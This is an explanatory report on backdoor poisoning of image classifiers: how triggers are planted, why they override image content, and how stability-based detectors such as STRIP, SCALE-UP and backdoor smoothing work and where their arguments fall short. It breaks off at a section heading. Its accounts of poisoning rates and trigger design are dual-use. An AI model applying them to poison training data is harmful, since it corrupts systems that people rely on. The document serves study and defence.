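# Why backdoor triggers make image classifiers ignore image content, and whether stable predictions reveal poisoning

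## Backdoored image classifiers and what a stable prediction is

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as digits, road signs or the faces of known people. A backdoored classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly but gives a label chosen by an attacker whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears. The attacker usually creates the backdoor by tampering with the training images. Some researchers call this a Trojan attack. In *BadNets*, one of the papers that opened the field, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and their backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

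Many backdoor triggers determine a classifier's prediction almost regardless of what else the image shows. The prediction therefore tends to stay the same when someone alters the rest of the image, and a family of detectors uses this stability as a sign of poisoning. The usefulness of that sign depends on what the tester alters and what they want to find out.

### From pixels to a label

An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a grid of 28 by 28 brightness values, or 784 numbers. A network passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, and the results become the inputs of the next layer. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities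 that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i. The prediction is the class with the highest probability.

Suppose a classifier gives three classes logits of 4, 2 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The margin is the gap between the highest logit and the runner-up, here 2, and a disturbance must close that gap before the predicted label changes. If the second logit rises from 2 to 3.9, the margin shrinks to 0.1 and the top probability falls to 0.51, but the label stays the same. A predicted label can therefore be stable even when its probability changes a lot.

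Training adjusts a network's weights so that its outputs on the training images match the supplied labels as closely as possible. It does not check where those labels came from.

### Planting a backdoor

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) poisoned 600 of 50,000 MNIST training digits. They stamped a nine-pixel square, covering 1.15% of the image, in the bottom-right corner of each and changed all 600 labels to 7. They then trained an ordinary small network on the altered training set.

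The 600 altered digits are the poisoned samples, and 7 is the target class. Shown clean images, meaning digits without the square, the trained network got 98.86% right. Shown triggered images, meaning test digits with the square stamped on, it assigned 99.86% of them to class 7. That second figure is the attack success rate. (It is most informative when the tester leaves out genuine sevens, which would mostly land in class 7 anyway.)

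Accuracy on clean digits does not reveal the attack. The same network trained without poison scored 98.62%, slightly worse than the backdoored one. Gu and colleagues also ran 90 versions of a single-pixel attack on MNIST, one for every pair of original and target digits, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. More recently, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) tested the patch attack on MNIST in *SoK*, a review of 183 defence papers that includes its own experiments. They trained a larger standard network, ResNet-18, and measured averages of 99.07% clean accuracy and 99.91% attack success.

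Gu and colleagues suggest that an attacker who could change the network's design would build two networks side by side, one to read digits and one to detect the square, and add a final stage that outputs 7 whenever the square is present. Attackers usually cannot change the design, so the weights of a single network have to do both jobs. Training on poisoned data finds such weights, and it may not need many poisoned samples. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports attack success above 90% on a face recognition system with around 50 poisoned samples alongside about 600,000 unmodified training images.

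### Kinds of trigger

The MNIST square is an input-agnostic trigger, meaning that one fixed trigger works on images of every class. Researchers call attacks with a fixed patch like this BadNets. Blend, from Chen and colleagues, lays a faint picture over the whole image, so that each pixel becomes α·k + (1 − α)·x, where x is the original pixel, k the matching pixel of the pattern and α a small fraction. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) introduced an attack that bends every image slightly with one fixed warp instead of adding a pattern. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced ISSBA, which uses a separate network to hide a short string in each image as invisible noise that depends on the image.

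ISSBA's trigger is sample-specific, which Li and colleagues define strictly to mean that no two different images carry the same trigger. WaNet applies the same warp to every image, but which pixels change, and by how much, differs from image to image. Whether WaNet meets the definition therefore depends on whether one counts the warp or the pixel changes as the trigger.

A source-specific trigger works only on images of certain original classes. Gao and colleagues built one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their trigger produced the label "horse" on 98.2% of stamped images of airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs, but on 19.7% of stamped ships and 12.4% of stamped trucks. To get this selectivity, the attacker must also stamp the trigger on training images from the other classes and leave their labels correct. Otherwise the network learns the simpler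 rule that any image with the trigger is a horse, and the trigger becomes input-agnostic. With a source-specific trigger, the label therefore depends on both the trigger and the image content, which weakens the case for expecting a prediction that ignores content.

A published attack may not work when other researchers try it. Nguyen and Tran reported 99.86% attack success for WaNet on MNIST, with full control over training. Abad and colleagues measured an average of 56.41% with ResNet-18, though two other network designs gave over 99%. When an attack succeeds only about half the time, the backdoor does not fire on many triggered images, and there is no reason to expect predictions on those images to be unusually stable.

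### What the tester disturbs

Prediction stability is how little a model's output changes when someone deliberately disturbs the image or the network. Calling a prediction "stable" is informative only if the reader knows whether the disturbance affects the image content, the trigger or the network.

The backdoored network labels an 8 with the square in its corner as a 7. Gao and colleagues blended other digits into this image, a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn, and the label was 7 every time. An 8 without the square got different labels depending on the digit blended in. Their detector, STRIP, is built on this contrast. But the backdoored image's label would almost certainly change if the square's nine pixels, about 1% of the image, were blacked out. That would leave an ordinary 8, and the network classifies ordinary digits correctly 98.86% of the time.

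Disturbing the network, for example by adding random noise to its weights, tests how strongly the weights tie the square to the label 7, compared with how strongly they tie pen strokes to the right digits. Even a complete account of how the stamped 8 responds to overlays and erasures would not include this.

In practice, a tester can rarely disturb the content alone, because the tester doesn't know where the trigger is. Overlaying a second image affects the whole frame, including the corner where a trigger might sit. This problem doesn't show up on MNIST because, as Gu and colleagues checked, the bottom-right corner is dark in every unaltered digit, so overlaying a second digit leaves the trigger square there intact. A Blend pattern spreads across the whole photograph, so changing any part of the image also changes the trigger. WaNet's trigger is a warping of the content itself, so the two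 can't be separated at all.

Stability-based detectors can therefore treat opposite behaviors as signs of a backdoor trigger. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) surveys both kinds. STRIP flags an image when its predictions stay stable under overlays, while TeCo applies a range of corruptions to an image and flags it when they affect its predictions inconsistently.

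### Three questions

People ask stability to settle three different things, and they have different material to work with in each case.

| Question | When it comes up | What the tester has | In the MNIST example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this input triggered? | The model is in use | One incoming image, usually the model | Does this 8 carry the square? |
| Is this training sample poisoned? | Before or during training | Training images and their labels | Is this digit one of the 600? |
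| Is this model backdoored? | After training, before use | The model, perhaps some clean images | Is there a pattern that forces the label 7? |

An input can be free of triggers even when the model is backdoored, as when the backdoored network receives a clean 8. If an image does activate a trigger, the model very likely has a backdoor. But normal predictions on a thousand clean images provide little evidence about whether the model is backdoored, because a backdoored model is supposed to behave normally on clean images.

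Poisoned samples and triggered images are also less alike than the MNIST example suggests. In one attack, Chen and colleagues blended a pair of sunglasses into 57 training faces at only 20% strength, then attacked with the sunglasses at full strength and succeeded more than 90% of the time. A stability threshold that suits the faint triggers in training may not suit the stronger ones at test time. In a source-specific attack, the attacker also plants some images that carry the trigger but keep their correct label. The trained model is meant to classify these images correctly, so a search for samples whose predictions stay on the target class would miss them.

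### The measures

Detectors that look at whole probability distributions often use entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If one class has all the probability, the entropy is 0; if two classes have half each, it is 1 bit; if ten classes share equally, it is 3.32 bits. Gao and colleagues average this entropy over the disturbed copies of an image. The average measures how unsure the network is about each copy, which is different from how much its predictions vary between copies. A network that confidently labelled one copy 3, the next 5 and the next 0 would have an average entropy near zero, even though its prediction changed each time.

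A detector compares such a score with a threshold to decide whether an image is triggered. Its false alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags as triggered, so flagging 20 of 2,000 clean images gives a rate of 1%. Its miss rate is the share of triggered images it passes as clean, so passing 40 of 2,000 triggered images gives a rate of 2%. Gao and colleagues call these the false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate. Moving the threshold to lower one rate generally raises the other.

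The false alarm rate and the miss rate don't depend on how common triggered images are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. If one image in 10,000 is triggered, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate raises about a hundred false alarms for every triggered image. When the attack is unreliable, triggered images on which the backdoor failed count as misses unless the researchers remove them before calculating the miss rate.

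AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a detector scores a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. If two triggered images score 0.9 and 0.6 and two clean ones score 0.7 and 0.2, there are four pairs of one triggered and one clean image. The triggered image scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the score separates the two groups but in the wrong order. A detector that treats stable predictions as suspicious would get such a value if predictions were less stable on triggered images than on clean ones.

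## How training lets one pattern outweigh the rest of the image

Gao and colleagues' backdoored MNIST network keeps outputting 7 when they overlay other digits on an 8 stamped with the trigger, a square covering only about 1% of the image. Simple arithmetic on logits explains much of this. The same trigger has to outweigh the content of every image the attacker might stamp, including those that point most strongly to another class. A trigger strong enough for those images is stronger than necessary on ordinary ones, so the prediction can stay the same even when their content changes.

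### The margin argument

Without a trigger, the content of most images gives some other class a higher logit than the target class. This report calls the difference the content margin. If the trigger adds a fixed amount T to the target class's logit, the network picks the target class whenever T exceeds the content margin, and the target class wins by T minus the content margin. To succeed on nearly every image, an attack needs a T larger than nearly every content margin. For example, if content margins in a dataset run from 2 to 11 and T is 12, the target class wins by only 1 on an image with a content margin of 11, but by 7 on an image with a content margin of 5.

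An example with three classes, where class 3 is the target, shows the effect of that surplus. It assumes that the trigger adds the same amount to the class 3 logit on every image, and that blending two images half and half averages their logits, which also halves the trigger's contribution. Neither assumption holds exactly in real networks. Image A has logits (6, 2, 1) and image B has (2, 6, 1), so the content margin is 5 for both.

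| Image shown to the network | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | (6, 2, 1) | 0.98, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Clean A blended with clean B | (4, 4, 1) | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 1.14 |
| A with a trigger adding 12 | (6, 2, 13) | 0.001, 0.000, 0.999 | 0.01 |
| The same, blended with clean B | (4, 4, 7) | 0.05, 0.05, 0.91 | 0.53 |
| A with a trigger adding 8 | (6, 2, 9) | 0.05, 0.001, 0.95 | 0.29 |
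| The same, blended with clean B | (4, 4, 5) | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | 1.41 |

Image B with the stronger trigger has logits (2, 6, 13), so it is also assigned to class 3 with probability 0.999. An equal blend of triggered A and clean B cuts the trigger's contribution from 12 to 6, but it also cuts the image content's lead over class 3 from 5 to 3, because A and B point to different classes and partly cancel out. Class 3 therefore still leads by 3. The label stays at class 3 until triggered A's share of the blend falls below about 31%, whereas clean A loses its label once its share falls below half.

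The weaker trigger also succeeds, with probability 0.95 on A. But in the half-and-half blend that probability falls to 0.58, and the entropy rises to 1.41 bits, higher than the clean blend's 1.14 bits. A detector that treats low entropy as a sign of a trigger would rank this triggered image as less suspicious than a clean one. An attack succeeds if the margin on the undisturbed image is positive, but the prediction is stable only if that margin is large enough to stay positive however the tester alters the image.

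Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, prove a related result for a linear classifier, in which each logit is just a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose training gives every image, clean or poisoned, a margin of at least τ. Take an image x of class s, and let v be the pattern that the attacker adds to get the target label t. Write g for the logits. The clean image requires g_s(x) − g_t(x) ≥ τ, and the poisoned one requires g_t(x + v) − g_s(x + v) ≥ τ. Because the classifier is linear, adding the two inequalities cancels x and leaves

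g_t(v) − g_s(v) ≥ 2τ

So the pattern alone must favour the target class over the original class by at least twice the guaranteed margin, τ. An image with a content margin of τ could still end up with a margin of only τ towards the target, which is no better than a clean image. The surplus comes from differences in content margin between images. If the largest content margin among the poisoned images is M, the same steps show that the pattern must contribute at least M + τ, so an image with a smaller content margin m keeps a margin of at least M + τ − m towards the target.

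Wang and colleagues also trained small nonlinear networks on points in a plane, with three classes of 500 training points each. Attack success was 92% with 10 added poisoned points and 99% with 100. In both cases, the largest margin anywhere in the plane was abnormally high for the target class, more obviously with 100 poisoned points. Their detector looks for the same imbalance in image classifiers by searching for the input with the largest possible margin for each class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) still uses the maximum margin as its statistic and adds a penalty term based on clean samples.

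A deep network isn't linear in its pixels, but its last layer is linear in its features, the numbers that the rest of the network passes to it. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, use this to split the margin of a triggered image into parts. If the clean image has features f(x) and the trigger changes them by δ, the attack needs

(w_t − w_j)·f(x) + (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ for every other class j

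where w and b are each class's weights and added constant (its bias) in the last layer, and Δ is a positive margin. The first term comes from the content, and the others have to outweigh it. This is true of any network with such a last layer, since δ can simply be defined as the difference the trigger makes. The three-class example goes further and assumes that δ has the same effect on every image, which the algebra doesn't guarantee.

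### Why training favours the trigger

The margin argument shows how strong a trigger must be to succeed, but it doesn't explain why training would make it that strong. The network could in principle memorise the poisoned samples one by one instead.

Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which for most classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the supplied label. Yu and colleagues work out what this does in the last layer. Each poisoned image with features f moves the target class's weights by an amount proportional to

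(1 − p_t)·f

where p_t is the probability the network currently gives the target class. In Gao and colleagues' training set, the features produced by the square are present in all 600 poisoned digits, so 600 pushes point the same way. The strokes differ from digit to digit, and their pushes go in many directions. Wang and colleagues make the same point about photographs: a class such as "bird" covers many species, views and lighting conditions, while the trigger repeats.

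The square also predicts the label perfectly in the training set, because every training digit with the square is labeled 7. Linking the strokes of an 8 to the label 7 would help with the stamped 8s but raise the loss on the thousands of clean 8s in the same set. Linking the square to 7 barely raises the loss on clean digits, because none of them has anything in that corner.

Clean-label attacks lack this conflict between content and label, because the attacker stamps only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. The content then predicts the label, so the network can learn the label with much less reliance on the trigger. Attackers often compensate by distorting the images so that their content is harder to learn from.

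The factor 1 − p_t helps explain why the trigger keeps getting stronger after it works on most images. When the trigger adds 12, image A from the example has a p_t of 0.999 and barely changes the weights. A poisoned image with a content margin of 11 has a p_t of only about 0.73, so its effect on the weights is nearly 300 times as large. Late in training, the poisoned images with the largest content margins therefore cause most of the increase in the trigger's strength, which applies to every other triggered image as well.

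This strengthening doesn't always appear in the same part of the model. Yu and colleagues compared models with different architectures and triggers on CIFAR-10. In some, the target class's last-layer weights were clearly enlarged. In a ResNet-18 with a Blend trigger, the weights looked much like those of other classes on average, but the target class had the largest bias. A bias can't carry out the attack by itself, because it raises the target logit by the same amount on clean and triggered images. It only reduces how much the trigger has to raise that logit.

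Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a small version of the problem exactly. They take two bell-shaped clouds of points, one per class, shift a fraction π of one class by a distance α in a fixed trigger direction, and give the shifted points the other label. Their classifier is

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

that is, an ordinary linear classifier plus one unit that responds to the square of the input along a direction u. On clean data, training sets β to zero, so the squared unit is off. Poisoning switches it on. When u lines up with the trigger, β grows in proportion to πα², and a triggered point, which lies about α along that direction, gets a contribution of (β/2)α². The trigger's effect on the margin is therefore proportional to πα⁴. Without the squared unit it is proportional to πα².

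The difference matters most when poisoned samples are rare. If the attacker cuts their number to a hundredth, keeping the same attack success takes a trigger ten times as strong against the purely linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the one with the squared unit. Seddik and Seddik checked this on points drawn from distributions fitted to real images. For MNIST 3s and 8s, with π at 1% and α at 1, attack success was 0.97 with the squared unit and 0.15 without it. These figures are for a u that is already ideally placed. When Seddik and Seddik trained u along with everything else, u reached between 60% and 95% of the best possible overlap with the trigger.

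If the response is squared, halving the trigger in a blend leaves a quarter of its contribution instead of half. In the three-class example, the trigger that added 12 to image A would add 3 in the blend with B, making the logits (4, 4, 4), a three-way tie. If the trigger-detecting part of the network saturated instead, so that half a trigger had the full effect, the logits would be (4, 4, 13) and the prediction would barely change. Two backdoors can therefore look equally strong on undisturbed images but behave very differently under blending.

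### How fast networks learn the trigger

If the trigger is easier to learn than the content, loss should fall faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tested this with nine attacks on CIFAR-10, poisoning 10% of the training images for each. In all nine, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones during the first few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). In six, the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs. Models generally learned an attack faster when it had a higher success rate or more poisoned samples.

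Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 means putting the same trigger in 5,000 images, as many as a whole class contains, so it is fairly unsurprising that the model learns the trigger quickly. But attackers can succeed with far fewer images. In a separate test of six attacks, Li and colleagues found that four reached nearly 100% attack success with 0.5% poisoning, or 250 images.

Despite the difference in average loss, individual poisoned and clean samples overlap considerably. Li and colleagues note that some poisoned samples keep a high loss, and that after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low one. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) also reports that networks generally learn poisoned samples more easily and that most low-loss samples are poisoned, but that some clean samples end training with a similar loss. To widen the gap, its method trains on all the samples, then deliberately raises the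 loss on the half that the network fits worst, which are mostly clean. The poisoned samples then stand out more among those with low loss.

Backdoors aren't always learned quickly, and one that is learned slowly can still be strong. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found cases where the loss fell more slowly on BadNets samples than on clean ones, although the attack eventually reached a high success rate. The suggested cause is data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly altering training images. Some alterations, such as cropping, can damage a small patch. Li and colleagues trained their attacks without augmentation because it weakens backdoors.

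Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, deliberately reversed the order in which a network learns the backdoor and the clean samples. They added cover samples, which are correctly labelled training images that contain the trigger and are also used in source-specific attacks. With these samples, the trigger no longer perfectly predicts the label, and the network fitted the clean samples first. Guo and colleagues also expect early learning of the backdoor to be unreliable with small triggers and low poisoning rates, but they regard cover samples as the more dependable way to weaken an attack.

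Cover samples put an upper limit on the trigger's strength. In the additive example, the amount T that the trigger adds must be more than the content margin on each poisoned image and less than the content margin on each cover image, where the original class is supposed to win. If the two sets of content margins overlap, no single value of T works for every image, and the trigger's effect has to depend on the content as well. Either way, there is much less room for a surplus.

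Learning speed is only indirect evidence about stability, because a loss near zero means that the network gives the target label a probability close to 1 on undisturbed poisoned samples. For example, image A with the trigger adding 8 has a loss of 0.05, but its prediction is unstable when the image is blended with another.

### How little of the image the prediction needs

A more direct test is to remove the content and see whether the prediction survives. The tester doesn't know where the trigger is, so Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, let an optimiser find out which pixels matter. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, gives each pixel a mask value between 0 and 1. Pixels with a value of 1 stay as they are, and pixels with a value of 0 turn into a random colour that changes at every step. If x is the image, m the mask and r the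 random colour, the network sees

x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·r

and the optimiser looks for the mask that minimises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + a‖m‖₁ + b·TV(m)

Here f is the network's output, either its logits or its features. The first term keeps that output close to the original, the second keeps the mask small, and the third keeps the mask smooth. The numbers a and b set the balance between the three terms. The part of the image that remains is roughly the smallest part that preserves the output.

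Huang and colleagues applied this to ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. On clean images, the mask was large and covered the main object. On images with patch or scattered-pixel triggers, it marked the trigger. Surprisingly, the masks were also small and sparse for eight attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, including WaNet and Blend, and they shifted away from the main object. The networks apparently ignored most of the trigger as well as most of the image content.

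Huang and colleagues then retrained models with simplified triggers. They kept the trigger only where the mask had a value above 0.05, about 40% of the image for the eight full-image attacks, and restored the original pixels elsewhere. Attack success hardly fell, and for three attacks it rose slightly. But they simplified the triggers only in the training images and tested the retrained models with the full ones. The experiment therefore shows that part of a trigger is enough to plant a backdoor, but not that the same part is enough to activate it. The masks themselves are better evidence for the second claim.

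Mask size can also be used to detect poisoned images, with small masks treated as suspicious. Across 12 attacks, three datasets and six network architectures, this method had an average AUROC of 0.965 on training images and 0.949 on test images, compared with 0.786 and 0.760 for STRIP. STRIP did better on CIFAR-10 BadNets images, at about 0.98 compared with 0.94. However, images that haven't been poisoned can also have small masks. Huang and colleagues ran the method on CelebA, a set of face photographs in which they had planted no backdoor, and looked at the 0.5% of images with the smallest masks for a gender classifier. Blond hair and heavy makeup were the most over-represented attributes in those images. The classifier had learned easy cues without a planted backdoor, and its predictions on those images also depended on very little of the picture.

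That a prediction can do without the content doesn't mean the network has thrown the content away. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, measured how much of it remains. They used mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity narrows down another:

I(X;T) = Σ p(x,t) log [p(x,t) / (p(x)p(t))]

Here X is the input image and T is the output of the network's last hidden layer, not the trigger strength T used above. A value near zero means that the layer's outputs are about the same for every image. In an ordinary network, this quantity would depend only on the number of images, because tiny numerical differences are enough to tell every image apart. Liu and colleagues therefore trained networks with random noise added inside them to mask these differences.

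With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Blend samples ended training with a mutual information close to zero, meaning the network kept little about them beyond the trigger's presence. WaNet samples kept somewhat more, and BadNets samples kept more than clean images of a single class. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network encodes both the BadNets patch and the original content, which fits with the poisoned samples' internal clusters splitting into subgroups during training. Part of the excess may arise because the poisoned samples come from all ten classes and so vary more than images of any one class, although the Blend samples were just as mixed and kept almost none of their content.

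"The model ignores the content" describes some backdoors more accurately than others. The margin argument requires only that the trigger's term be larger than the content's. With Blend, the content term has nearly vanished, so the margin should be about the same on every triggered image. With BadNets, the label can stay fixed while the margin still varies with the content. These patterns also depend partly on the poisoning rate. At 1% poisoning, WaNet samples also dropped to near zero, and the network's outputs on BadNets samples became less certain.

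### A theorem in which training images vote

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, offer a different explanation of stability. Their detector multiplies all of an image's pixel values by a number such as 3 or 5 and checks whether the label changes. To explain why triggered images keep their label, they replace the neural network with kernel regression, a method in which every training image votes for its own label and similar images get heavier votes. The weight of training image xᵢ when the model classifies x is

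K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−2γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

where ‖x − xᵢ‖² is the sum of squared pixel differences and γ sets how quickly the votes fade with distance. The target class's score is its share of the total vote. The theorem states that, as the number of poisoned samples approaches the number of clean ones, the model gives a triggered image the target label even after multiplication by any n ≥ 1.

The proof compares each poisoned training image with its clean twin, the same picture without the patch. A new triggered image is equally far from both twins outside the patch but matches only the poisoned twin inside it, so the poisoned twin is closer and its vote has more weight. If every clean image has a poisoned twin, the poisoned votes add up to more than half. For n above 1, the proof also assumes that certain products of trigger values and pixel differences average out to about zero. This fails for a pure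 white patch, because white is at least as bright as whatever it replaces, but the resulting error favours the target class. The proof also assumes multiplied pixels can grow without limit, whereas the detector caps them at full brightness.

The bigger difficulty is the number of poisoned samples. Equal numbers of poisoned and clean samples mean a poisoning rate of about 50%, but Guo and colleagues trained their backdoored models with 5 to 10%. This gap matters because a small patch barely changes the distance between two images. Their BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10 covers 4 by 4 pixels of a 32 by 32 image, or 1.6% of the area. Suppose two unrelated images typically vote for each other with weight e⁻², about 0.14, and that pixels differ by about as much inside the patch as outside it. When the kernel model classifies a triggered image, a clean training image's vote then has 97% of the weight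 of its poisoned copy's vote. With equal numbers, the poisoned samples get 50.8% of the vote. With 5% poisoning, there are 19 clean images for each poisoned one, so the poisoned samples get only about 5%. The kernel model would then leave nearly all triggered images in their original class, and there would be no working backdoor whose stability needed explaining.

A larger γ gives the patch more weight, but not usefully. For the poisoned samples to outvote the clean ones at 5% poisoning, each would need at least 19 times the weight of its clean twin. Under the same assumptions, an unrelated image would then have a weight of about 10⁻⁸². Only near-copies of the incoming image would have any influence, and a new photograph has no near-copies in the training set.

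The theorem also covers only triggers that replace or blend pixels with one fixed pattern. ISSBA's noise differs from image to image, yet it is one of the two attacks that Guo and colleagues use to demonstrate the effect. They add informally that the result should hold when a network overfits its poisoned samples, and they list this overfitting as a requirement of their method. The proof doesn't establish this informal claim, which is closer to the margin argument than to a count of votes.

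The kernel model doesn't account for a neural network learning which features to compare. Guo and colleagues take the model from work on the neural tangent kernel, which describes networks whose internal features stay almost fixed during training. Seddik and Seddik compared a network trained with nearly fixed features to the same network trained with features that could change. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, a weaker trigger was enough to backdoor the network with changing features at every poisoning rate they tried. A network that can learn to detect a 16-pixel patch can give it more weight than its small share of the pixel distance between images.

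Guo and colleagues also tested poisoning rates well below those their theorem covers. When they poisoned only 0.4% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the attack succeeded on fewer than 70% of triggered images. Where it succeeded, the predicted labels were still stable enough under multiplication to separate the triggered images from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.95.

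## Measuring how flat the model's output is around a triggered image

In *Backdoor Smoothing*, Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020, revised 2021) found that when a trigger works, adding random noise to the triggered image rarely changes its predicted label. They call this backdoor smoothing because the model's output is flatter around triggered images than around clean ones. One might expect a little noise to return a triggered image to the class of its clean original, since the two images usually differ only by a small patch or a faint pattern. Earlier papers encouraged this expectation by describing backdoors as shortcuts between classes.

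### The measure W

To measure flatness around an image, Grosse and colleagues make many noisy copies of it. Each copy adds an independent random number to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The network labels each copy, and the share of the n copies with label k is

pₖ = (number of copies labelled k) / n

W is the entropy of these shares:

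W = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

If all 250 copies of an image get the label 7, W is 0. If 245 get the label 7 and 5 get the label 9, the shares are 0.98 and 0.02, and W is 0.14 bits. If the copies split 150, 75 and 25 among three labels, W is 1.30 bits. W stands for "wobbliness", so a low W means a flat output.

Unlike STRIP's average entropy, W uses only the predicted labels, not the network's probabilities. If the network gives every copy a probability of 0.51 for label 7 and 0.49 for one other class, W is zero but the average entropy is about 1 bit. W therefore shows whether noise changes the label, but doesn't measure how much margin remains when the label stays the same.

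Grosse and colleagues found that the average W rises slightly with the number of noisy copies and levels off at around 250 copies. A label that noise would produce once in a thousand copies is absent from a batch of 250 about 78% of the time, so a W of zero means that other labels are rare near the image but doesn't rule them out. The choice of σ matters more than the number of copies. At σ = 0.01, the noise was so weak that W no longer varied between clean images.

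### Triggers that work and triggers that don't

For the main experiments, Grosse and colleagues overwrote pixels in the bottom-right corner of training images with one of five small patterns. They poisoned the data in three ways.

| Set-up | Poisoned images | Label on poisoned images | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target | 15% of the training data | One target class | First comparison; CIFAR-10 correlation and variance test |
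| Shifted labels | 15% of the training data | The class after the original one | Fashion-MNIST correlation |
| Light poisoning | About 250 of more than 50,000 | Chosen by the attacker | Fashion-MNIST variance test |

They trained a small network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, and it classified about 90% of clean images correctly. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but stopped training early, at about 60% accuracy on clean images, because they suspected that overfitting might affect flatness. The attacks generally succeeded about 99% of the time on both datasets.

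The first comparison used 25 clean Fashion-MNIST images and 25 with a working trigger. W was much lower on the triggered images, especially at small σ. As a control, Grosse and colleagues stamped test images with a pattern that wasn't in the training data. The network still classified 89% of these images correctly, and W stayed high. A patch in the corner therefore doesn't flatten the output unless the network has learned to respond to it.

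They then asked whether the model's output is flatter around triggered images when the backdoor is better learned. On CIFAR-10 they trained 24 networks, half with one pattern and half with a smaller one, and compared each network's attack success with its average W on a batch of triggered images. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was −0.77. Kendall's τ, which uses only rankings, was −0.5, so in about three out of four pairs of networks, the one with the more successful backdoor had the lower W. On Fashion-MNIST, with shifted labels, the Pearson correlation was −0.58 and Kendall's τ was −0.49.

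Grosse and colleagues excluded four of their 24 CIFAR-10 networks because the backdoors did worse than guessing. That leaves 20, but they report 17 cases. Their p-value for the Pearson correlation, 0.000075, fits a sample of 20; with 17 it would be about 0.0003. The 79 Fashion-MNIST cases are pairs of a network and a class, drawn from only ten networks. Cases from the same network aren't independent, so the very small p-values for Fashion-MNIST overstate the evidence.

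The correlation may also arise because the average W includes triggered images on which the backdoor failed. Suppose W is always 0.1 when the trigger works and 1.0 when it doesn't. A backdoor with 40% success then has an average W of 0.64, and one with 90% success has an average of 0.19. The average falls as attack success rises, even though predictions on successfully attacked images are no more stable. In SCALE-UP, even an attack that often failed gave unusually stable predictions on the images where it succeeded. Averaging W over only the successfully attacked images would separate the two explanations.

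Part of the correlation could also come from differences between the two triggers rather than between stronger and weaker versions of the same backdoor. The smaller pattern was harder to learn, and on CIFAR-10 all the networks trained on the larger one learned it very well.

Grosse and colleagues interpret low W to mean that other features become irrelevant once the trigger is present. This interpretation can't be right for the shifted-label attack, where a triggered image of class 3 should get label 4 and one of class 6 should get label 7. The network has to recognise the original class to give the intended label. Low W there means that small noise doesn't disturb the network's classification of the content and trigger together. It doesn't show that the content could be swapped for something else without changing the label.

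### The variance test

Grosse and colleagues also tried using W to tell active triggers from inactive ones. In each of two settings, they trained three clean networks and nine backdoored ones. They computed W on a batch of clean images and on a batch stamped with a candidate pattern. The pattern was either the trigger from training or one the network had never seen.

They compared the two batches with the Levene test, which checks whether two groups of numbers are equally spread out. It measures how far each value lies from the centre of its own group, then compares the average distances. If the clean images have W values of 0, 0.4, 1.2 and 1.6, their average distance from the mean is 0.6. Triggered images with values of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1 have an average distance of 0.05. Variance helps distinguish the batches because noise barely changes the model's output for nearly all triggered images,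 but changes it much more for some clean images than for others.

The test separated active triggers from inactive ones with an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST. The second result is more useful because light poisoning is closer to what an attacker could do unnoticed.

To use these scores, the tester needs a candidate pattern and a batch of images to stamp it on. A single suspicious image provides only one value of W, which has no variance, and Grosse and colleagues didn't test a threshold for single images. They also found that the test flagged patterns that a defence had reconstructed on networks with no backdoor, and their results for universal adversarial perturbations were inconclusive.

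The early stopping on CIFAR-10 may have exaggerated the contrast. A network that misclassifies 40% of clean images probably has small margins on many of the others, so noise can easily change its predictions on them. Grosse and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 91.8% accuracy, but used it only to choose the settings for W on clean images.

### Why the nearby class doesn't matter

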